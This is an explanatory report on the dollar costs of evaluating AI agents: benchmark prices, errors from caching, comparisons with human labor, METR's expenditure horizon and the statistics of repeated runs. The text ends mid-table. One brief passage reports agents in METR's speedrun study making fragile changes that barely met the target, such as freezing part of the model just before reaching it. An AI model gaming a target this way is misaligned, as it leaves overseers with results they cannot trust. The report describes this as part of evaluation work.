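Senior SWE-Bench tests whether an agent's code works and is well written. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met both standards on 34.7% of tasks, at average costs of $2.98, $1.80 and $0.99, respectively.

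Those prices cover only output tokens and leave out everything the agent reads. Output accounted for $3 of the $46 bill in the earlier 400-step example, and about a third of the cost in the GPT-5.5 runs used to price AISI's token limit. If output's share of Claude Fable 5's cost falls in that range, its full token cost was between about $9 and $46 per run.

Counting input could also change the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5's, but a model that produces little output may still process a lot of input. These prices also leave out grading, for which the benchmark averages the scores of two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

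Ehrenberg's team ran each agent three times and ran the top models at every available level of reasoning effort, which took tens of thousands of runs. If the output of each run cost $1 to $3, 20,000 runs would cost $20,000 to $60,000, not counting input.

### Research tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours

The best recent prices for longer work come from *Beyond Final Scores*, the August 2026 study that includes the $90 runs mentioned at the start. Li and colleagues gave agents working but deliberately slow or weak software and asked them to improve it. The 36 tasks include training models, speeding up systems, solving puzzles and writing GPU code in CUDA. Each task has a time limit of between 2 and 12 hours.

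An automatic checker scores the final version from 0 to 1, based on how it compares with the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model made three runs per task. These are the results for the five models with a stated average cost:

| Model | Cost per run | Average score | Average of the best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.00 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
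| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $4.30 | 0.502 | 0.668 |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.90 | 0.572 | 0.674 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best scores, but it wasn't necessarily the best value. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost $49.50, and the best of them scored 0.772 on average. One run of Claude Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 and scored 0.739. Someone who can wait for three results and has a checker to choose between them would do better with GPT-5.5, for a little over half the money.

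Cheaper models can compete with GPT-5.5 if they are run several times and only the best score is kept. Three LongCat runs cost $11.70 and gave a best score of 0.674, slightly above the 0.663 that GPT-5.5 averaged for $16.50. This works because the models differ less in their best runs than in their typical ones.

The costs depend heavily on how long the agents worked. GPT-5.5 used an average of 3.2 million tokens and 70 minutes per run, although every task allowed at least two hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 6.0 million tokens and 66 minutes. GLM-5.2 used 29.4 million tokens, nine times as many as GPT-5.5, so its runs cost twice as much even though its tokens were much cheaper. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 and Gemini often stopped before using all their time. If they had continued, their runs might have cost more and perhaps scored higher.

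CUDA tasks cost the most on average and puzzles the least, although model-training tasks took the longest.

Li and colleagues priced every input token at the full rate, which greatly raises the reported cost of runs this long. If GPT-5.5 had received the discount for cached input on 94% of its input, as it did in the runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded, its average cost would fall from $16.50 to roughly $3. The same share of cached input would cut Claude Opus 4.7's input cost by about 85%, if its cached price is a tenth of the full price. Applying the discount to every model would probably leave Claude Opus 4.7 the most expensive, but the gaps between the others could change.

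The main comparison was also a small part of the study's cost. At 108 runs per model, the five models in the table used about $16,000 of tokens, out of about $100,000 for the whole project. The other two models are very unlikely to account for the rest, because they would have had to cost more than four times as much per run as Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the money must have gone to follow-up experiments, such as testing whether agents learn from earlier attempts and how they perform in other scaffolds. A research group that budgets only for the main results table could run out of money long before it finishes.

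Few other benchmarks with runs this long publish dollar costs. The clearest example is Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, which reports an average cost of $397 for GPT-6 Astra, using the same full-price method.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was designed to show cost next to accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, on its first 21,730 runs. By November 2026, HAL reported a total of 26,597 runs across nine benchmarks.

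Costs varied widely around the $1.84 average. A pass on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across models, while a pass on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000 and decided against it.

Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* lists what that model cost on the other benchmarks. Dividing by the number of tasks, and then by the success rate, gives a price per run and a price per success:

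| Benchmark | Tasks | One pass | One run | Success rate | One success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $180 | $3.61 | 54.0% | $6.68 |
| GAIA (finding information) | 165 | $1,307 | $7.92 | 28.5% | $28 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | $412 | $9.16 | 51.1% | $18 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $625 | $9.62 | 7.7% | $125 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | 50 | $1,351 | $27.03 | 61.0% | $44 |

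CORE-Bench and SciCode cost almost the same per run, but each solved task cost seven times as much on SciCode because the model solved only five tasks there.

The last row is the average of two passes. One cost $1,790 and solved 54% of the tasks. The averages and ranges in Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* imply that the other cost $913 and solved 68%. The same agent therefore cost about twice as much on the pass where it solved fewer of the same 50 tasks. Long failed runs might explain this, but so could a change in the settings or the cost tracking.

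HAL's home page combines the better score from two passes, 68%, with their average cost, $1,351. This implies a cost of about $40 per success, but the actual cost was about $27 in the better pass and $66 in the other.

Higher spending often did not produce better results on HAL. The most expensive entry was among the best available for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, for example, two combinations of scaffold and model cost $171 and $1,577 but differed in accuracy by only two percentage points.

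Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models with less and more reasoning. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. This result may not apply to current models. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting had a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small for a long run. Most comparisons also used a single pass, so some of the drops in accuracy may be due to chance.

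More reasoning didn't always raise the cost. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a pass with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $464 with high reasoning and $506 without it, and the high-reasoning pass solved two more tasks. An agent that reasons longer may need fewer steps and so use fewer input tokens. The difference is small and comes from one pass each, so it could also be luck.

Princeton has stopped adding new models to HAL to concentrate on measuring how reliable agents are, so HAL's prices are mostly for models from 2025. These prices go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper.

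Scaffolds also become outdated. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51.1% of tasks for $412 with CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for that benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code later solved 77.8% for $87. When the Princeton team corrected grading errors by hand, Opus 4.5's score rose to 95.5% and its cost per solved task fell from about $2.49 to $2.03. The team now considers CORE-Bench solved.

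The official SWE-bench leaderboard has similar problems. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes it as infrequently updated, although its team had just tested a new set of models. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

### An error of up to 12 times

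A larger problem is that HAL overstates the cost of running SWE-bench. The scaffold it uses, SWE-agent, gets the discount for cached input, but HAL calculates the cost as if every token were charged at full price. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, and the leaderboard page includes the same caveat.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) measured how much this matters by counting the tokens of each type in HAL's logs and recalculating every cost from one list of prices, including the discount for cached input and any charge for storing it.

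In the most extreme case, HAL reported $489.29 for a pass of 50 tasks, while the new calculation gave $41.76. This lowers the cost per run from $9.79 to $0.84, a factor of 11.7. Srinivasan and Menzies attribute the difference to how HAL counted cached tokens, but if cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, ignoring the discount can inflate a bill by a factor of ten at most. Something else must have contributed. It may have been a later price cut, because they used the most recent price they could recover for each model.

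The cost gaps between HAL and Vals AI are about the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $9.28 per run on HAL and $0.81 on Vals AI, with scores of 72% and 70%. GPT-5 cost $3.26 on HAL and $0.27 on Vals AI. HAL's 50 tasks are a random sample of the same 500, so differences in the tasks are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Caching is probably the main reason, and the difference in scaffolds may account for the rest.

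The error also affects comparisons within HAL, because it inflates costs more for agents that take many steps. This could make such an agent look like poor value when it isn't.

On the 48 tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies could compare, the corrected costs were $170.78 for the most accurate agent and $34.16 for a cheaper one. The cheaper agent solved seven fewer tasks, but 48 tasks are too few to show that it is less accurate in general. The corrected costs exclude hosting, paid tools and human review.

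### Which prices can be compared

The table below lists the main published prices, including some from earlier sections. "Failures" shows whether the average includes the cost of failed runs, and "caching" shows whether it reflects the discount for cached input.

| Source | Date | Unit | Cost per run | Caching | Failures | GPUs | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-bench | 2024 | Average of solved runs | $1.59–2.59 | Not stated | No | Not needed | No |
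| Shi and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | Pass of 500 tasks | $1.43–1.87 | Not stated | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | September 2026 | Average of 500 runs | $0.01–4.00 | Apparently | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Princeton University, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2025 | Pass of 50 tasks | $0.08–32 | No | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Srinivasan and Menzies, two agents on the same benchmark | November 2026 | Pass of 48 tasks | $0.71 and $3.56 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
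| Kapoor and colleagues, nine benchmarks | 2025 | Average of 21,730 runs | $1.84 | Not for SWE-agent | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ehrenberg, Senior SWE-Bench | July 2026 | Average run, output tokens only | $0.09–3.43 | Doesn't apply | Probably | Not needed | No |
| Li and colleagues, AI research tasks | August 2026 | Average run, limit of 2–12 hours | $3.90–89.90 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2026 | Average run, limit of 3 hours | $3.71 (hy4), $397 (GPT-6 Astra) | No | Yes | No | No |
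| MLE-bench, o1-preview | 2024 | Pass of 75 tasks, limit of 24 hours | $74 | No | Yes | Yes | Almost free |
| PaperBench, o1 | 2025 | One run, limit of 12 hours | $484 | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The closest match is between the June prices that Shi and colleagues collected and those on Vals AI's leaderboard. Both cover the same 500 tasks and include failed runs. GPT-5.5 cost $1.52 per run in one and $1.36 in the other, which is about as close as we could expect with two different scaffolds.

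Princeton's prices for SWE-bench are best compared with each other, and only roughly, because of the caching problem. Srinivasan and Menzies's corrected costs are better for comparing the same agents, or for comparison with Vals AI's figures.

The cost figures for the research tasks and the terminal benchmark both count all input at full price and exclude hardware and grading. It's fair to conclude that an hours-long run with an expensive model costs tens or hundreds of dollars at full token prices, compared with a dollar or two for a typical software repair. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Vals AI's leaderboard prices for short repairs include the caching discount, while the prices for long runs don't, and long runs benefit most from the discount.

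Two rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because Yang and colleagues left out the cost of failed runs and Ehrenberg left out the cost of input tokens. Their prices look similar to the $1 to $2 per run that other sources report, but would be considerably higher if they included all token costs.

MLE-bench and PaperBench come closest to reporting a full cost, but they used models that are now old. Someone planning a similar evaluation today could reuse their figures for GPU hours and the number of grading criteria, but would need new token counts and prices for everything else.

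## How agent costs compare with human costs

A $90 research run or a $397 terminal run is expensive for a benchmark but may cost less than paying someone to do the same work. At the wage METR used in its original comparison, $90 buys 38 minutes of a software engineer's time, and $397 buys 2 hours and 46 minutes.

On tasks they can solve, agents often cost a small fraction of what a person would be paid. This cost advantage shrinks or disappears near the limit of the agents' ability, where many attempts fail. It also depends on who would otherwise do the work, since one person may need five minutes for a repair that takes another an hour and a half.

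### Pricing an hour of human work

The usual way to estimate the human cost of a task is to multiply the time a person needs by an hourly wage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, used $143.61 an hour. This is the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours, which implies a salary of about $287,000 a year. At that rate, a two-hour task costs $287. In later work, METR used $150 an hour, which matches a starting salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher.

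These are high wages. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares people and agents across several occupations, the human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, about what the Google engineer earns in ten minutes. *AgentSynth* (2025), a paper on generating test tasks automatically, prices graduate students' work at $25 an hour and allows for rates as low as $2 an hour in some countries. If an agent costs $20 for work that takes a person an hour, that is a seventh of the engineer's wage but four-fifths of the graduate student's $25.

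The number of hours is just as uncertain as the wage. METR's human times come from skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they usually start without any knowledge of the particular project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with real repairs to one of METR's own programs. The costs below apply the $143.61 wage to the times they recorded:

| Repair | Maintainer of the program | Outside contractor |
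|---|---|---|
| Fix an error when saving a plot | 5 minutes ($12) | 81 minutes ($194) |
| Correct a statistical calculation | 20 minutes ($48) | 113 minutes ($270) |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes ($12) | 93 minutes ($223) |

The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers, and their version of the statistical repair still needed changes before METR could use it. An agent that spent $50 on each repair would cost much less than a contractor but more than a maintainer.

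Agents' success rates on these repairs fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. For example, agents failed to add the comments in all 30 runs, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. METR's human costs are therefore closer to the price of hiring an outsider than to the price of asking someone who already knows the code. The gap between the two prices is probably smaller on METR's usual tasks, which it designs to need little background knowledge.

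METR's averaging method slightly understates what people cost. It uses the geometric mean of successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours, or $574. The arithmetic mean is five hours, or $718. A salary also leaves out benefits, equipment and management.

### The one-time cost of timing people

METR's first time-horizon study used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. At $143.61 an hour, that work would cost about $363,000. METR's actual bill may have been quite different, because it paid contractors partly through bonuses and used its own staff for the shortest tasks.

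The $363,000 pays for a way to measure models, not for getting a job done. Spread over the paper's 12 leading models, it comes to about $30,000 per model, and that share falls with each new model measured. Someone deciding whether to give a two-hour job to an agent or an engineer should leave it out and compare the agent's cost with the engineer's $287.

Failed attempts account for much of the cost of timing people on tasks. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, so METR paid for about nine hours of work, worth $1,270, for each successful attempt.

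Writing the tasks is another one-time cost. According to *AgentSynth*, the 175 simulated office tasks in a benchmark called TheAgentCompany took 3,000 hours to create, or about 17 hours each. That is $34 to $425 per task at $2 to $25 an hour, and about $2,460 at the Google wage. The AgentSynth system generates tasks for about 10 cents each, but an evaluator who wants a human comparison still has to pay people to attempt them.

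### How failed runs change the ratio

Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would earn for the same task. They concluded that evaluators could spend much more on each run and still pay less than what a person would cost.

That ratio is now historical, as it comes from models released up to early 2025. It also covers only successes, and the best of those models completed only about half of the tasks. Someone who needs the work done has to pay for the failures as well:

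agent's cost per success / human cost = *S*/*H* + (*F*/*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here *S* is the average cost of a successful run, *F* the average cost of a failed run, *H* the human cost and *p* the share of runs that succeed. If a successful run costs 10% of the human price, the full ratio is:

| Share of runs that succeed | If failures cost the same as successes | If failures cost four times as much |
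|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 170% |
| 10% | 100% | 370% |

A factor of four is realistic, since SWE-Effi found roughly that factor for failed software repairs. At that factor, the agent costs more than the person when its success rate is below about 31%.

Counting failed runs greatly raises the break-even point for GPT-6 Astra, a current model, on the terminal benchmark. Its successful runs cost $101 on average, which would pay the Google engineer for 42 minutes, so Astra looks cheaper than a person on any task longer than that. When failed runs are included, the cost per success rises to $838, and the tasks Astra solved would have to take the engineer an average of 5 hours and 50 minutes for the costs to be equal. These costs ignore the discount for cached input, so the real break-even point is probably lower.

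A fair comparison should count failed human attempts too. If half of human attempts succeed, as on METR's longer tasks, the human cost per success may be about twice the cost of one attempt. But METR's contractors probably failed more often than employees would, because their pay rewarded them for giving up early on a hard task and moving to one where they could earn more. Kwa and colleagues think this explains many of the failures.

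### Toby Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were becoming less competitive with people as they took on longer tasks. Agents stay equally competitive if the tasks they can do become three times longer each year and the cost of doing them also triples. If the cost grows faster than the length, using an agent to replace an hour of human work becomes more expensive.

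Ord defines an agent's *hourly cost* as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in hours of human work. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $50 to run, its hourly cost is $25, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR deliberately spends more than a given score requires. Instead, he used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the cost per task. For each curve, he identified two points:

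- The *sweet spot* is where the hourly cost is lowest. Before it, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less.
- The *saturation point* is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly marks where the curve flattens.

These are the hourly costs he read from the chart:

| Worker | On shorter tasks | Near its limit |
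|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (tasks of 1.5 hours) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (tasks of 45 minutes) | $120 (tasks of 2 hours) |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the final plateau) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 (sweet spot) | Not given |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

A person's hourly cost stays almost constant because METR uses human time to define the length of a task, but models become much more expensive near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task that takes a person 2.7 times as long.

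At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 to attempt a 1.5-hour task that a person could do for $180. It would also fail half the time, because 1.5 hours is its time horizon, which METR defines as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost $1,050 on average.

Ord concludes that there is "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical use of agents will lag further and further behind METR's time horizons. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the weakest part of this evidence because METR estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an older model, and Ord suspects the real costs were several times lower. If they were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $8 an hour at its sweet spot and $70 at its full horizon, well below the human price.

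The sample is also small. Some models submit an answer only when their budget is about to run out, so their curves look flat until a sudden rise at the end, which makes it hard to tell where they level off. A later METR chart measures tokens used instead of dollars spent. Longer horizons still go with higher token use, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller, which supports Ord's suspicion about the prices.

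The chart's cost also appears to be the most an agent may spend on each task, and many runs will use less. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon with a limit of $100 per task. Ord's method gives $50 an hour. If the agent usually solves two-hour tasks for $10, those successes cost only $5 an hour, and the higher limit mainly helps with harder or longer tasks. Solving more of these lengthens the estimated horizon, but using the limit they need as the cost of two-hour tasks overstates what the agent usually spends on them.

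Kwa and colleagues found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human price, while Ord found costs at or above it. The results differ partly because Kwa and colleagues measured the cost of successful runs, including many on easy tasks, whereas Ord estimated the cost of pushing a model to its limit.

### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score with leading models fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They compared current and past prices for running benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. They attribute the fall to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

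If o3's price of $350 an hour fell at that rate, the same ability would cost $35 to $70 an hour a year later. It would drop below Ord's human price of $120 in about six to eight months. This is only a rough guide, because prices for multi-hour agent tasks may not fall at the same rate as the benchmark prices in the study.

Ord compares each model at the limit of its own ability, so his argument is consistent with falling prices. The cost of 1.5-hour tasks can fall while the newest model costs more per hour on ten-hour tasks. METR notes that Gundlach and colleagues make the same distinction and found that reaching the best available performance still requires more and more spending.

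Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responds to Ord's broader argument that AI progress increasingly depends on inference, the computation used to run a trained model. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but someone has to pay for inference each time the model runs. Epoch AI argues that this burden may not last, because the dollar cost of a given ability falls rapidly. It also considers the data on reinforcement learning, a training method behind many recent gains, too thin to support Ord's conclusions, and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. These points do not directly challenge Ord's hourly figures.

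*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates the additional computation that larger tasks need from additional computation used on the same task. If an agent spends $10 on a one-hour task and $80 on an eight-hour task, its hourly cost is the same. Ord's measure accounts for task size by dividing by the length of the task, but it does not account for the problem with spending limits described above.

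It is not yet clear whether hourly costs at the limit are rising over time. Ord's plots show that models with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, but he notes that his analysis still lacks a plot of hourly cost against release date. The evidence on falling prices is probably more useful to a buyer. If an agent can already do a task but the best agent is too expensive today, the task may be affordable within a year.

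### When people give better value

Time horizons are calculated by scoring each task as either solved or failed. Many research problems have no natural end, because a program can always be faster or a model more accurate. For these problems, it makes more sense to measure how much improvement each extra dollar buys.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early comparison of agents and people on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as writing a faster GPU program or turning the small language model GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. METR recorded how their scores changed as they spent more time or money. Agents scored higher than people on small budgets but lower on large ones, and METR reports the same pattern in PaperBench. RE-Bench's spending figures left out the cost of experiments.

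When Kwa and colleagues later used the RE-Bench tasks, they counted a run as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 40% of its runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. The people had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

In July 2026, METR defined a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that budget, and the person does above it.

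If an agent beats a person when each has $1,000 to spend, running it twice often isn't enough to beat the person when each has $2,000. METR explains this by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches finds few new apples on a second run, while a person with a ladder can keep picking.

### Pricing a 1% speed-up

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 records.

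To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two people who had contributed 25 of the records between them. The six records they described in detail took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussion. It estimated about 10 hours per 1% improvement, but its estimates were too low for the records METR could check, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to match the contributors' own figures. The resulting 16 hours would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

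The true figure could be much higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors used, and the contributors' GPU costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

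### What the agents achieved for $10,000

METR gave six models one long run each, with a limit of $10,000 and five days. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. A 1% improvement on that time saves less than a second.

Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100 GPUs, while the human contributors mostly tried ideas on a single GPU. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and that the agents ran more experiments than necessary.

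Agents could mistake a lucky measurement for progress, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, equivalent to 22 hours of human work. It made training about 1.5% faster by the end of its run, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training 4% faster.

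Some of the agents' changes were also too fragile to use, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes amount to speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which would have cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labor.

At this estimate of human costs, cheaper experiments wouldn't lengthen the horizons much. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its full 1.5% for almost nothing, a person could have matched it for $3,750, so its horizon couldn't have exceeded that amount. The agent would have to find more improvements to reach a longer horizon.

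METR measures the money an agent saves separately from the horizon, because at the crossing point the agent and the person cost the same. The saving is the largest gap between what a person would have charged for an improvement and what the agent spent on it. For example, if an agent spends $500 on a 1% improvement that a person would have charged $2,500 for, it saves $2,000. A research group would then spend money on the agent only until its returns fell to the human rate, and pay people for the rest.

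### How much the human estimate matters

The horizon changes a great deal with the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated it for the two best models with a lower and a higher estimate:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost of a 1% improvement from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27. At the lower rate, a person could match the agent's total improvement for about $1,500, which is less than the agent spent to reach it. Only the agent's first few improvements still cost less than a person would.

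The $14,400 figure is higher than the run's $10,000 limit, so it must be based on the assumption that the agent would have found little or nothing more with the extra money. METR considers the order of the models more reliable than the exact horizons, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row. With only one run per model, luck could have improved either result.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to other problems or newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on this contest, and earlier AI systems had already found some of the easier improvements. In test runs that started from a much older record, models seemed to reuse later records from their training data. METR found no sign of this in the main runs, so those improvements were probably real discoveries. The Decoder notes that the study doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5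 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experiment covers agents working alone, although many researchers work with them. A person and an agent together should do better than either alone if the person uses the agent only where it helps, but METR's earlier research found that access to AI can also make people less productive.

An expenditure horizon is the budget at which people overtake the agent, so it doesn't exist if the agent gives better value at every budget. METR suggests that evaluators could then compare the cost of reaching the same score. For example, if a person needs $5,000 and an agent needs $500, the agent costs a tenth as much.

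### Giving each task to the cheaper worker

An organisation doesn't have to choose between agents and people for all its work. Erol and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called *cost-of-pass*, which METR describes in its review of ways to measure agents. It is cost per success, calculated separately for each task. The lowest cost-of-pass for a task is then

min(*C*₁/*p*₁, *C*₂/*p*₂, …, cost of a qualified expert)

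where each *C* and *p* belong to one of the available models. Averaging this minimum over many tasks gives the cost of assigning each task to the cheapest worker that can do it.

Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour and an organisation has three tasks:

| Task | Small model | Large model | Expert | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute repair | $0.50 at 50% = $1 | $5 at 90% = $5.56 | $50 | Small model, $1 |
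| Two-hour program | $2 at 1% = $200 | $40 at 50% = $80 | $300 | Large model, $80 |
| Eight-hour research task | Never succeeds | $300 at 10% = $3,000 | $1,200 | Expert, $1,200 |

Choosing the cheapest worker for each task costs $1,281, compared with $1,550 for experts alone and about $3,086 for the large model alone. Most of the $1,281 still goes to the expert, because the task that agents do badly is also the longest. An organisation that judged the large model by its total cost would miss the $220 the model saves on the two-hour program.

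The formula assumes that the organisation knows each model's chance of success on each task and can keep trying until one works. With a new task, it may be more realistic to let an agent try once, check the result, and pay a person if it fails. The expected cost is then

*C* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*

where *V* is the cost of checking and *H* is the cost of the person. This is cheaper than going straight to the person if *C* + *V* is less than *pH*. If checking costs $25, the two-hour program would cost $215 on average instead of $300, but the research task would cost $1,405 instead of $1,200.

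Checking an agent's work matters most for short tasks. In the study of METR's own repairs, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempt. At that rate, an agent that tries a five-minute repair has to succeed more than 70% of the time to save any labor, even if the agent is free. Easier repairs were usually quicker to judge, so the real threshold is probably lower. GDPval, a 2025 benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, includes the costs of expert review and redoing failed work in its comparison.

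On very long projects, people may also have to supervise the agent while it works. Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that the agent in their ten-week project was cheaper than a researcher. At $150 an hour, the 70 to 140 hours of supervision would cost $10,500 to $21,000. The fair comparison is with the hours a researcher would have spent on the project, which the study didn't measure. Ten weeks of full-time work would cost about $60,000, but a researcher could have done other work while the training jobs ran.

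## Why repeated trials of long runs are expensive

Every comparison between agents and people depends on how often the agent succeeds. Measuring that takes repeated runs, and the number of repeats multiplies everything else in the bill:

bill = tasks × repeats × agents × cost per run

If five agents attempt 20 tasks once each at $90 a run, the bill is $9,000. With six runs per task, the number METR uses, it is $54,000.

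Most researchers run each task only once, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. Bendinelli and colleagues say that high costs limited them to five runs per condition in their study of simulated mechanical systems, and that having so few runs limited their statistical power.

### The same agent, a different result

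*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, accidentally tests how often repeating a run changes the result. It compares an agent working alone with one that gets feedback from a simulated user, but the feedback starts only after a failed first attempt, so the two first attempts are repeats of each other. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) had a different result the second time. On one project, the score fell from 30% to zero.

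The researchers had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. Runs can still differ at this setting, even though the model should always pick the likeliest token. Small rounding differences arise depending on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests, and a single one can change which token the model picks.

A one-word difference can change the rest of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to add a feature to Django, a web-programming framework. The model's first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

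### How much a repeat reduces the uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent *T* tasks and runs each one *k* times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average score:

variance = *B*/*T* + *W*/(*Tk*)

*B* measures how much the agent's true chance of success varies between tasks. *W* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, the variance between runs of that task is *p*(1 − *p*), and *W* is the average of this over all tasks. Repeating each task shrinks only the *W* term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

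The *standard error* is the square root of the variance. The measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true score 95% of the time.

METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours (a third always solved, a third never, a third sometimes) give realistic values. If "sometimes" means half the time, the average score is 50%, and

*B* = [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.167

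*W* = (0 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.083

These are the standard errors for 20 such tasks, in percentage points:

| Runs per task | Cost at $90 a run | If the tasks represent a wider class | If only these 20 tasks matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
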